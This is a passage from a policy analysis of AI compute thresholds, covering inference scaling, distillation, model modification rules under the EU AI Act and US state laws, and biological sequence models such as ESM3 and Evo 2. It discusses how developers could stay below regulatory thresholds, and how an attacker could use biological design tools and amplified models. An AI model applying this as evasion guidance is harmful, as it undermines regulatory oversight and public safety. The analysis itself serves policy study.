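Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off on newer models in August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so it has an interest in whether thresholds work.

He matched test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He then grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the model produced during the test, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. On all four tests he studied, models trained with more compute generally scored higher for the same number of tokens.

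To measure the trade-off, he compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He states that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which would be a factor of 25. But his token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both 1.2 and 1.4 fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude for most language tasks.

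Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. If the smaller model had a third as many active parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take only about five times as much compute. The trade-off may therefore take less additional inference compute than either of his figures implies.

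He also found that, among models released in each half-year, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens, and the runs that used the most tokens usually didn't get the best scores. On most of the tests, however, the number of tokens used to get the best score grew over time, so newer models can make use of longer answers.

The models in these comparisons also differ in age, developer and training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a fairer comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and lets users set how much they reason. Training the larger model took about nine times as much compute, 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the EU threshold. The larger model scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench,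 which tests agents that use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

The larger model generally gained more from extra inference on the harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but this result suggests the opposite. If the smaller model gains less on those tasks, extra inference will widen the gap between the two models there. The evidence is limited, since the comparison included only two effort settings for each model.

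He also concludes that models trained with more compute need fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance. Laber and colleagues offer a partial counterexample. They gave five models from one family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, simple problems of increasing length, such as adding a list of numbers. The larger models could handle much longer lists. In the fitted curves, success declined over a scale of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. But when a small model solved a problem, it used about as many tokens as a large one. In that study, the small models' disadvantage was failure on long problems, which extra tokens may not fix.

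Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that many of his figures are estimates, because developers of closed models rarely disclose training compute. He had too few results to tell whether the trade-off is changing, and most of the tests cover science and other subjects with checkable answers. He also didn't study repeated sampling, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest possible savings. His plateaus show how much a model gains in a single run, and someone who can make and check thousands of attempts might get much further.

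### When the training saving runs out

A developer trains a model once, but the model uses compute every time it answers. In a hypothetical comparison, Model A took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, has 100 billion active parameters and answers a typical query in 1,000 tokens. Model B took a tenth as much compute to train, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and has 30 billion active parameters. It writes 20,000 tokens to reach the same answer quality. That is 20 times as many as Model A, which is between the factors of 14 and 25 from Ruiloba Portilla's analysis.

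At two operations per parameter for each token, the compute per query is:

Model A: 2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

Model B: 6 × 10^10 × 20,000 = 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP

Model B took 1.8 × 10^25 fewer FLOP to train but uses an extra 10^15 FLOP on every query. The extra compute cancels out the training saving after 18 billion queries (1.8 × 10^25 / 10^15).

| Queries answered | Model A, training and inference (FLOP) | Model B, training and inference (FLOP) |
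|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 18 billion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 365 billion | 9.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^26 |

A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would use up the saving in 18 days. After a year, Model B would have used nearly five times as much compute as Model A. If B took 100 times as much compute per query as A, the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks, the saving would last only about 900 million queries, or less than a day. The simple formula also underestimates Model B's compute, because the operations it leaves out matter more in long answers.

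A company that expects heavy use therefore has a strong reason to use more compute for training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer that plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. The developer could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text until it was just as good. Training would take more compute, but the smaller model would need less compute to run, and total compute would fall by 17%. Developers of mass-market models thus have an economic incentive, regardless of the law, to increase training compute towards a regulatory threshold.

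Cheaper computation doesn't remove this disadvantage. Epoch AI, replying to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so the burden of inference may be temporary. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of getting a given score on one broad set of tests fell 73-fold per year, though another of his methods gave 27-fold. If the cost of running both models fell at the same rate, Model B would become affordable for many more uses, but each of its answers would still cost six times as much as Model A's.

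None of this restrains someone who needs only a few answers. Suppose an attacker wants to break into a particular computer network and has Model B make 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each. That takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.03% of the compute used to train the model. At the price that Heim and Koessler assume for training, this would cost about $420, or $4,200 if the chips ran a tenth as efficiently. Training Model A would cost about $14 million.

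Ord makes the same point about stolen models. A thief would still have to pay for all the inference needed to run a rival chatbot, which makes the theft less worthwhile. But a thief who wanted help with a chemical or biological weapon would need good answers to only a few questions, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide them. Villalobos and Atkinson expect developers to use amplified models on a small scale too, for example to speed up their own AI research.

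The EU presumes that Model A poses systemic risk but makes no such presumption about Model B, and the American state laws cover neither. This matters because both models could give the attacker the same help, and the harm from one successful attack doesn't depend on how many other people use the model. It might not have mattered much if Model B had been ordinary for its time and expensive to use. The European Commission could designate Model B as posing systemic risk if it or its experts tested the model with enough tokens to discover what it could do.

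A developer that plans for repeated attempts can also get more out of a fixed amount of training compute. Roberts and colleagues looked for the best combination of model size, training text and number of attempts, and concluded that developers should train a much smaller model than usual on much more text. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the inference compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. A developer could do this without adding anything to its official training-compute total. However, all the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for larger ones are extrapolations.

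### Training the next model on amplified answers

Ord's other argument concerns computation inside the company. A developer gives its model a lot of inference compute, saves the answers, and trains a new model to match their quality without the long reasoning. The new model starts from a higher level, so it can produce still better answers with extra inference, and the developer repeats the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

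The Go program AlphaGo Zero began with random network parameters and learned from its own searches. After 40 days of training, it had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it used search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone reached 3,055 without search, because it had learned much of what the searches found.

Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program always learned from a reliable result. Most uses of a language model have neither. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made the process work for language models. He says it is not at all clear that it would work, and that it might stop after a few rounds or succeed only in mathematics and programming.

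Ruiloba Portilla considers this the more serious of Ord's two arguments, although his evidence for it is indirect. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and running them has become much cheaper. Both trends make it easier to generate large amounts of training data. But developers would also want smaller models to serve customers cheaply, so the trends don't show that anyone is running the loop.

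The process would get little outside scrutiny while it stayed inside a company. Ord points out that EU oversight depends on a model being placed on the EU market, so a developer could make its internal models much more capable without the public or regulators knowing.

It would still be partly counted, because the Commission's rules include the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the older model that generated it.

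## Distillation and the reuse of existing models

Excluding the older model's training compute from the total matters most in distillation, where a student model learns from an existing teacher model. Much of the student's ability may come from a training run many times larger than its own.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that comes next in the text. Given "She put the letter in the drawer", it learns to predict "drawer" after "She put the letter in the" and learns nothing directly about other words that could have followed.

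A developer can get more information from the same sentence by also running a teacher on it. The teacher might give "envelope" a probability of 40%, "drawer" 20% and "bin" 10%, with almost nothing for "soup". The training program then adjusts the student's parameters to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, so a single example trains the student on how well each possible word fits. According to Epoch AI, distillation from a strong teacher can add more ability per FLOP of student training than ordinary pre-training.

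The developer can also train the student on text that the teacher wrote. It sends the teacher questions, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token, like any other text. The student benefits from the text itself, because a teacher can write out every step of a solution where a web page might give only the result. Epoch AI classes this as synthetic data and keeps the word "distillation" for matching the teacher's probabilities, but many developers use the word for both.

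Matching a teacher model's probabilities usually requires a copy of the model, while training on its answers requires only an account with the company that runs it.

The student is usually weaker than its teacher because it has fewer parameters to store what it learns, and because it copies the teacher's mistakes. A student trained only on answers to maths problems may improve at little besides maths.

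### How much compute a teacher saves

DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from Google's language model BERT, was an early success. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how little compute distillation can take when the student model already has some ability. It used its reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation scored 47%.

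If each example was 10,000 tokens long, the set contained 8 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so writing the examples took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the student on them once took another 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is about one five-thousandth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. They base this on student models such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The estimate is generous because it assumes that a student a tenth of its teacher's size keeps comparable ability, which is often untrue. In their plot of students and ordinary models of equal performance, the best students needed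 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

Distillation may not save compute once the compute used to train the teacher is included. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that ordinary training is generally the better use of compute if a developer must first train a teacher and wants only one student. Distillation does better when the teacher already exists or will be used to train several students.

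Large developers are often in that position. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta, which distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from the much larger Behemoth. Such companies want small models mainly because they are faster and cheaper to run, so they would distil them with or without a compute threshold.

Companies without a large teacher model can use another company's, sometimes against the owner's wishes. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders can't easily check the claims.

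If the accusation is accurate, the compute involved was small. A model with 200 billion active parameters would use about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to produce all 16 million exchanges at 2,000 tokens each, roughly a thousandth of the EU threshold. A training-compute threshold is therefore unlikely to detect this kind of copying.

### A student that stays under the threshold

Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training takes far more compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 200 billion active parameters using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses it to train a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

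| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Running the teacher on the same text | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^24 |
| **Total without the teacher's training** | | **6.7 × 10^24** |
| Training the teacher | | 5 × 10^25 |
| **Total with the teacher's training** | | **5.7 × 10^25** |

The student is below the EU threshold unless the teacher's training counts. Running the teacher makes up 89% of the total without that training, so the total depends more on the teacher's size than on the student's. If the teacher had more than about 310 billion active parameters, the student would cross 10^25 even without the teacher's training. A developer could stay below the threshold by using the teacher on only part of the text. In this example, using it on a tenth of the text would reduce the total to 1.3 × 10^24.

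Neither total describes the student's ability well. Counting the teacher's training gives the student a higher figure than the teacher itself, although the student is almost certainly weaker. If ordinary training needs 2.5 to 10 times as much compute as distillation for the same ability, the student's own 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP are equivalent to between 1.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training. Both figures are below 10^25, so leaving out the teacher's training classifies this student correctly.

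The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can misclassify a larger student even when the compute used to run the teacher is counted. Suppose the developer trains a student with 60 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens and runs the teacher on half of them. Training the student takes 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP and running the teacher takes 3 × 10^24, for a total of 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Even at the lower saving of 2.5 times, the student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that such a model poses systemic risk.

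### What the EU guidelines leave out

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines lets providers omit the compute used to train "parent models" for distillation, even when a model serves as its own teacher. However, providers must count the compute used to run the teacher when it generates private synthetic text. The annex doesn't specifically mention the teacher's output probabilities, but they contribute directly to what the student learns, so the general rule should cover the compute used to produce them.

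The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently, telling clients that anyone who distils a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take the original model's training into account. This contradicts the annex, under which only parameter updates count towards that lower threshold. The 8-billion-parameter student is over 10^23 FLOP on that measure anyway, so its provider would have the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model.

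Another part of the guidelines may still bring a student model into the stricter class. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, partly because distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a provider's student counts as a later stage of a systemic-risk teacher, it is part of a systemic-risk model whatever its own compute total.

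The guidelines don't specify when that is the case. A student fine-tuned on a few billion tokens of its teacher's answers has no large pre-training run of its own, so it looks like later development of the same model. The 8-billion-parameter student was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its provider could reasonably argue that this run started a new model.

The student's starting parameters may also change the count. DistilBERT's developers copied every other layer from BERT instead of starting with random parameters. The Commission requires providers to include the compute that trained any parameters they reuse in this way. If the 8-billion-parameter student started with some of its teacher's parameters, its official total could rise from 6.7 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^25. This would put it above the threshold, while a quite similar student that started with random parameters would remain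 below.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the students, hoping that no regulator asks about the teacher. The guidelines partly address this, since they treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Using a teacher to train a product's student model could well qualify, although the guidelines don't give that example.

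### Modified models and the one-third rule

Developers also reuse models by modifying them directly, usually by fine-tuning a model that another company has made available. The Commission considers the company that modifies a model to be the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

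A third of the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher is 1.7 × 10^25. Another company could therefore use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the teacher without meeting the criterion, although a new model trained with that much would be presumed to pose systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other model.

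A company that exceeds the limit when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text takes ten times as much compute as training one with 10 billion parameters on the same text. A fixed limit would treat the change to the larger model as more significant merely because of the model's size.

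The rule leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to another provider's 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the company doesn't become a provider under the one-third criterion because it added less than 3 × 10^24. If the original provider did the same work, it would have to notify the Commission, because it must track the total throughout the model's life.

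The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. DLA Piper has seen fine-tuning materially change the capabilities of downloadable models with far less compute. DeepSeek's distilled models are a public example. By the usual formula, pre-training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its reported 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the distillation added less than a thousandth of that. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but a company that looked only at the compute threshold would conclude that it had no new duties.

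Pistillo and Villalobos would use a limit of 15% for a related purpose. They recommended that the US count fine-tuning towards its threshold only when it took more than 15% of the compute used for the original training. They reasoned that a model's loss varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement needs to be about 2% to be distinguishable. In the scaling law they use, that requires training compute to increase by this factor:

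0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The proposed limit is 15%, rounded up from the 14.4% increase. It would spare regulators from tracking the many minor changes made to models. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

But a limit based on average loss is a poor guide to particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning technique that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Their limit would leave that compute out of the total, along with most of the reasoning training that made early reasoning models much better at mathematics.

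### Other ways to reuse earlier training

A developer can also use model expansion, which means copying a small model's parameters into part of a larger one and then training the whole. The larger model learns faster because part of it has already been trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. In one comparison, the expanded model needed about half as much compute as one trained from scratch, and training the small model took only 1% of the total.

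Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission's guidelines, which now require providers to count the small model's training. This stops a developer from splitting a large run into two smaller ones and reporting only the second, but it hardly affects the compute saved by expansion. A model that would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could take about 8 × 10^24 with expansion, and adding the small model's 1% would still leave it below the EU threshold of 10^25. To account for this saving, Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the thresholds for expanded models, to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the US. Allowing for the largest savings would lower them to about 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

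Reinforcement learning can also reuse trained agents. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate tasks to a new one, which can eventually outperform them. In an experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps and eventually beat it by 42%. Reincarnation uses an earlier agent to speed up the training of its successor. Matching the earlier agent took 10 to 15 times less compute, and surpassing it took 2 to 5 times less. Both results come from agents trained on games and similar tasks, so they may not carry over to language models.

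### The American clauses

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had the most detailed rules on modified models. It covered "derivatives" of any model that met its compute and cost thresholds. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defines derivatives to include unmodified copies, copies changed by methods other than fine-tuning, copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and copies combined with other software. The bill's limits on use and release applied to derivatives as well as to the original, according to its digest.

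A fine-tuned copy became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos think the clause on derivatives could have included distillation. That seems doubtful, because every kind of derivative in the definition was a copy of a covered model, and a student model with its own parameters isn't a copy, even if it learned everything from a covered model.

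New York's first law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), addressed distillation directly. It treated a student as a frontier model if its teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, and if the student's final training run cost more than $5 million. At the training price Heim and Koessler assume, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter student would cost about $500,000 to train, so the law would not have covered it even if its teacher had been large enough.

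The definition covered supervised learning, where a model learns from given answers, but apparently not reinforcement learning in which a teacher scores the student's own attempts. The student also had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could argue that its student was not capable enough to qualify. The law's $100 million spending test would also have exempted a start-up that distilled one student for $6 million.

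The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article that contained the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the signed version has no such clause. Like California's law, the new law counts compute from the original training run and from any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the same rule in Illinois.

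These words could cover a modified copy of a model, but they hardly fit a student model that starts with new parameters. The repeal also makes it harder to argue that New York's legislators meant to include distillation by implication.

The state laws are lenient toward companies that make small changes to existing models. If a company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it, the resulting model is over the threshold because the original training counts. But New York's definition of a frontier developer also requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so a company that only fine-tunes the model has no duties. One Senate amendment to the Illinois bill proposed to state explicitly that the original developer isn't responsible for versions made by unaffiliated people.

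### Whether the teacher should count

The best argument for leaving out the teacher's training compute is that counting it would burden small developers. Suppose a start-up buys a billion tokens of answers from the 200-billion-parameter teacher and fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Producing the answers takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP and training on them takes 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price, the two together cost about $300. If the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP counted, the start-up would have the same duties as the company that trained the teacher. It probably also couldn't calculate its own total, since few developers publish their training compute.

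Defenders of the exclusion can add that the teacher is already regulated. Its provider has to test it for dangerous abilities, and a student that learned only from this teacher is unlikely to exceed it. If the provider finds nothing alarming, regulators have some reason not to worry about the student either. This argument is weaker when the student gets further training, as kickstarted agents do.

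A student model may be weaker than its teacher but more dangerous if the teacher has dangerous capabilities that are well guarded. The teacher's provider can make it refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Those protections don't automatically carry over to a student that somebody else trains and publishes for download.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. One would apply the full duties to any student model whose teacher was over the threshold, and so to the start-up that spent $300. The other would lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. With their factor of ten, the EU threshold for such models would be 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $700,000. With the better-supported factor of 2.5, it would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

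A lower threshold is the more workable remedy because it spares the smallest developers and doesn't require anyone to know the teacher model's total training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. They concede that the number could rise quickly, since distillation takes few resources. Orca, for example, was built by a team of six. The rule would also need to set a minimum level of reliance on a teacher, because much of the new text on the web now comes from chatbots, so almost every new model learns a little from older ones.

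The case for excluding the teacher's compute is weakest when the same company trains both models. That company knows both compute totals, can afford the tests and decides whether to release the teacher. Counting the teacher's compute in these cases would burden no start-up, and the company could reuse much of its work on the teacher's risks. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle already suggests this approach, but the guidelines would have to make clear that it includes students with their own pre-training run.

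That would still not cover a well-funded company that distils a rival's model, with or without permission. The Commission could designate the student model, but officials in the three American states could not.

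## Small specialised models and unusual hardware

A model can need little training compute because it benefits from a teacher model's compute, or because it learns from only one kind of data. Biological sequence models, which learn from proteins or DNA, are the main example of such specialisation. The largest ones with published totals took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models and a fiftieth of the threshold in the American state laws. Biologists have nevertheless used such models to design proteins, and even small viruses, that work in the laboratory.

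### Why one kind of data takes less compute

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, and nearly all proteins use the same 20 amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A model trained only on proteins doesn't need parameters for grammar, history or programming. Its training data are unusually clean, because evolution has eliminated most of the sequences that don't work.

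Developers can reduce training compute further by building knowledge of the subject into the model. AlphaFold's developers designed it around the geometry of proteins and trained it on protein shapes measured in the laboratory. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts the training compute of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, at about 150 times AlphaFold's. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA), according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Evo 2, which puts AlphaFold at about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or one seven-hundredth of the EU threshold.

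ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, has less built-in knowledge and works more like a language model. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe turning each protein's sequence, shape and function into tokens, hiding some of them and training the model to predict them. A user can then specify some features of a protein and have ESM3 fill in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By the formula, that is enough to train on 1.8 trillion tokens, a little over two passes through its 771 billion tokens of data.

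The developers tested ESM3 on green fluorescent protein, a glowing jellyfish protein that biologists use to label cells. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that they gave the model the structure of a few amino acids from the protein's core and made 96 of the proteins it designed. One was unlike any known protein and glowed, though 50 times more faintly than natural ones. They then had ESM3 improve that design, made another 96 proteins and found several about as bright as natural ones. The brightest differed from its closest known relative in 96 of its 229 amino acids.

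More compute helps in biology. Hayes and colleagues also built versions with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the larger models could solve harder design problems. But Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* and concluded that data limit progress more than compute does. It suspects that compute matters even less for abilities that help with misuse.

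### How large later models have become

In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that the training compute of these models had grown 8 to 10 times a year for six years. Growth at that rate from xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers finished training in mid-2023, would have taken the largest model past 10^26 FLOP by January 2026. The published totals are far lower:

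| Model | Data | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6% |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | 20% |

The figure for EDEN comes from its developer, Basecamp Research, and is plausible. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that EDEN has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens, which implies 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found that growth slowed after 2021. Biological models are therefore unlikely to cross the EU threshold soon, even if they become much more useful.

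### The two gates in EU law

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to a specialised model only if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it counts as general-purpose, which the European Commission judges mainly by whether the model generates language, images or video. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities.

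All but one of the Commission's examples of excluded models used 10^24 FLOP of training compute, ten times the threshold in the first criterion. Models that play chess or forecast the weather do not meet the second criterion because they generate neither language nor images. A transcription model generates text, so it appears to meet both criteria, but the Commission excludes it because transcribing is all it does well. For the same reason, it excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs.

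A weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still be too narrow to fall under the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission couldn't designate it as posing systemic risk either, because only general-purpose models can be in that category. That is sensible for a weather model, but the guidelines also exclude models of "physical systems", which could include protein models.

### The case for designating ESM3

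Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU should apply its strictest model rules to ESM3. They concede that ESM3 fails at the second gate on the Commission's current reading of the law.

They argue that the AI Act allows a broader reading. The Act doesn't define the "significant generality" required of a general-purpose model, and ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, such as designing proteins and predicting their shapes and functions. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Another recital names help with weapons development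 as a systemic risk.

The guidelines allow this argument, because a model that fails the language test can still count as general-purpose in exceptional cases. But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins. If that range is general enough, a chess program that plays, annotates games and composes puzzles might qualify too. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences could also refer to general models that can process DNA as well as text.

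Even if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models before designating it. ESM3 was a leading protein model in 2024, but it can't do most of what a leading language model can.

Qureshi and colleagues also appear to have made a mistake about compute. They focus on the 1.4-billion-parameter version, which anyone can download, and state that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the 98-billion-parameter version. By the usual formula, the small version would have needed 165 passes through its training data to use that much compute. It would need about 15 passes to reach 10^23 FLOP, so it may not meet even the first threshold. The largest version does meet it, but users can access that version only through the developer's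 online service, which filters requests.

Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines so that a model with many uses in one field can count as general-purpose. Alternatively, lawmakers could amend the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose. Amending the Act would take longer, but it would avoid broadening the meaning of "general" and imposing the Act's documentation and copyright duties on many harmless biological models. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

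### What biological models add to the risk of misuse

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven is one in 10 million. Doubling the chance at four steps multiplies the total by 16, to 1.6 in a million. But if the attacker can't get into a laboratory at all, the chance at one step is zero, so the total is zero even with a better design.

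They concede that their ratings are subjective and untested. They also cite the opposing view of Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools very capable but unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

Researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria. ScienceBlog reports that 16 of the designs, about 5.6%, produced working phages that killed the target bacteria and left unrelated strains unharmed. At that success rate, a laboratory that tested 50 designs would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that worked.

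However, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* notes that the phage genome was relatively small, with 11 genes. Phages are also easy to test on bacteria in a dish, while an attacker has no similarly quick way to find out whether a virus would spread among people. The experiment is good evidence that a model can help design a working virus, but much weaker evidence that it could help someone start an epidemic.

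Training data can matter more to this risk than compute. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data, and the model does no better than chance on some tasks involving those viruses. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus data from the training set of the downloadable ESM3, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. These removals weaken the case that this version poses a systemic risk.

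Removing the data isn't a lasting protection once the model is published, because other people can fine-tune it on the missing data. Few developers take even this precaution. In Epoch AI's survey, 95% of leading general language models had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Only 3% of all the models had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities before release. These figures show how little developers check, but they don't measure the danger, since many of the models may be harmless.

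Neither Qureshi and colleagues nor Epoch AI reports a controlled trial of how much a biological model helps someone trying to cause harm, so the size of the added risk is still a matter of judgement.

### The revoked American threshold for biology

The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained with "primarily biological sequence data", a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26, and had no language test for them. The lower threshold made sense because biological models need much less compute, and the general one would have missed them all.

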